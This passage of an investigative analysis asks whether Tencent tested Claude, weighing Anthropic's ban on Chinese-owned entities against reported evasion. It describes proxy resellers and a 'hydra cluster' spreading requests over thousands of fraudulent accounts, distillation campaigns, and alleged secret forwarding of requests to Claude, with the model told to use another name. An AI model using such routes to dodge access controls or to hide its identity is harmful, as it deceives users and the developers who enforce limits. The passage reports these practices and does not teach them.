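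### Anthropic's rules on Chinese-owned companies

Tencent was not supposed to have access to Claude. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but for a long time a Chinese company could sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic closed this gap on 5 September 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's new terms of service exclude any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't offer Claude.

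The rule applies wherever the business operates. A Singapore company 60% owned by Tencent could not use Claude, but a 40% stake would not by itself exclude it. The agents' inboxes came from servers in Hong Kong, but this also makes no difference.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's reasons are that governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that those companies could use Claude to build tools for rival militaries or to improve their own AI through distillation. The article also cites the Financial Times on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that companies use to get around such controls.

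Anthropic enforces its restrictions, but people have evaded them on a large scale. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 670 per fraudulent account. If each of the 213 places from the Amap fleet's busiest day had one run of 100 model requests, the total would be 21,300 requests, or about 0.13% of the traffic in those campaigns. Anthropic could easily have missed a test of this size.

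A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of its seven categories of harm. In one distillation case, someone had used a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable, so the restrictions had not stopped everyone from using those models either. In another case, a criminal group used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, almost twice as long as the Amap fleet was active.

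Anthropic's restrictions make it only somewhat less likely that Tencent was testing Claude. Tencent's legal department presumably would not have approved an official account, but a small evaluation team running a temporary study might have been less careful.

### How Claude could have reached the sandbox

The simplest way to get access to Claude would be through an account in the name of an employee or of a company outside China. The team would pay Anthropic directly, and its own records would correctly show that it was testing Claude. This would work until Anthropic noticed who was behind the account.

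Buying access from a reseller is easier. According to Fortune (2026), the companies in the February campaigns reached Claude through proxy services that resell access to Western models. Such a service opens many accounts and gives customers a single address for their requests. It forwards each request through one of the accounts and returns Claude's answer. If Anthropic bans an account, the service uses another. Anthropic said one of these networks, which it called a "hydra cluster", ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread requests over different keys and cloud providers.

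The customer has to trust the reseller. A dishonest one could charge for Claude but send the requests to GLM, with an added instruction telling GLM that it is Claude. Tencent's records would then list Claude, and the agents might call themselves Claude, but their code would still look like GLM's. This would explain both the labels and the comparison of code, but that is only weak evidence that it happened. The test of 96 services described earlier found only one running a substitute, although resellers that operate against Anthropic's rules may well be less honest than the average service.

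Lastly, Claude could have done some of the work without Tencent knowing if Tencent was testing a Chinese model on its developer's own servers and that developer secretly sent some requests to Claude.

| How the team obtained the model | Name in Tencent's records | Model that did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Account with Anthropic | Claude | Claude |
| Honest reseller | Claude | Claude |
| Reseller that substitutes a cheaper model | Claude | another model |
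| Chinese provider that forwards requests | the provider's model | Claude for some requests |
| Downloaded copy on Tencent's machines | the downloaded model | the downloaded model |

The last row may be the most likely for GLM. A cloud company can download an open model and run it on its own machines, which is cheap and keeps the test questions private. Requests to a downloaded model could secretly reach Claude only if the software around the model forwarded them.

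### The accusation against DeepSeek and Moonshot

Anthropic has accused two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of forwarding requests in this way. Ведомости's *Anthropic обвинила китайских ИИ-ботов в перенаправлении запросов в Claude* (2026), a Russian news report from 10 September, says that they allegedly redirected users' requests to Claude in secret and presented the results as their own models' answers. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic said that the companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts and exposed sensitive military and government data in the process.

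The evidence comes from what Anthropic can see of its traffic, and the mention of sensitive data suggests that this includes the content of requests. In the February campaigns, the companies allegedly scripted their conversations with Claude to produce useful training material. Those scripts would be unlikely to contain government secrets, but real customers sometimes paste confidential documents into a chatbot. If such documents arrived through accounts linked to DeepSeek, they probably came from DeepSeek's customers.

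That still leaves some doubt about what happened to Claude's answers. A company might copy its customers' questions to Claude and keep the answers as training data, while its own model replied to the customers. The requests reaching Anthropic would look much the same if the customers were getting Claude's answers. A good test would be to send DeepSeek's service a question containing a unique phrase, then check whether the phrase reached Anthropic and whether the reply matched Claude's answer word for word. Some of the accounts may also have belonged to an outside business that built its product on DeepSeek and used Claude as a backup. Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

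Even if the accusation is true, it does not explain the labels very well. It concerns DeepSeek and Moonshot, while the agents' code resembled GLM, which Zhipu makes. Given the timing, the accusation probably refers to the operations in Anthropic's September report. If so, Anthropic had disrupted the activity by the end of August, a month before the first Amap scans, though the companies could have opened new accounts since then.

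A provider that wanted to pass Claude off as its own model would also have to hide Claude's name. It could easily do this by telling Claude that it has a different name, which worked in the July tests with the name Kimi. Unless the provider was careless, secret forwarding should therefore produce Claude agents that call themselves Kimi or DeepSeek.

The programs could help test for forwarding. If a provider sent a random fifth of all requests to Claude, and an agent made 30 requests, the chance that Claude handled none of them would be about 0.1%, so nearly every run would contain a mixture of two coding styles. If the provider forwarded whole conversations instead, about a fifth of the runs would be entirely in Claude's style. That would look the same as Tencent deliberately including Claude in its test, and only the provider's or Anthropic's records could show which had happened.
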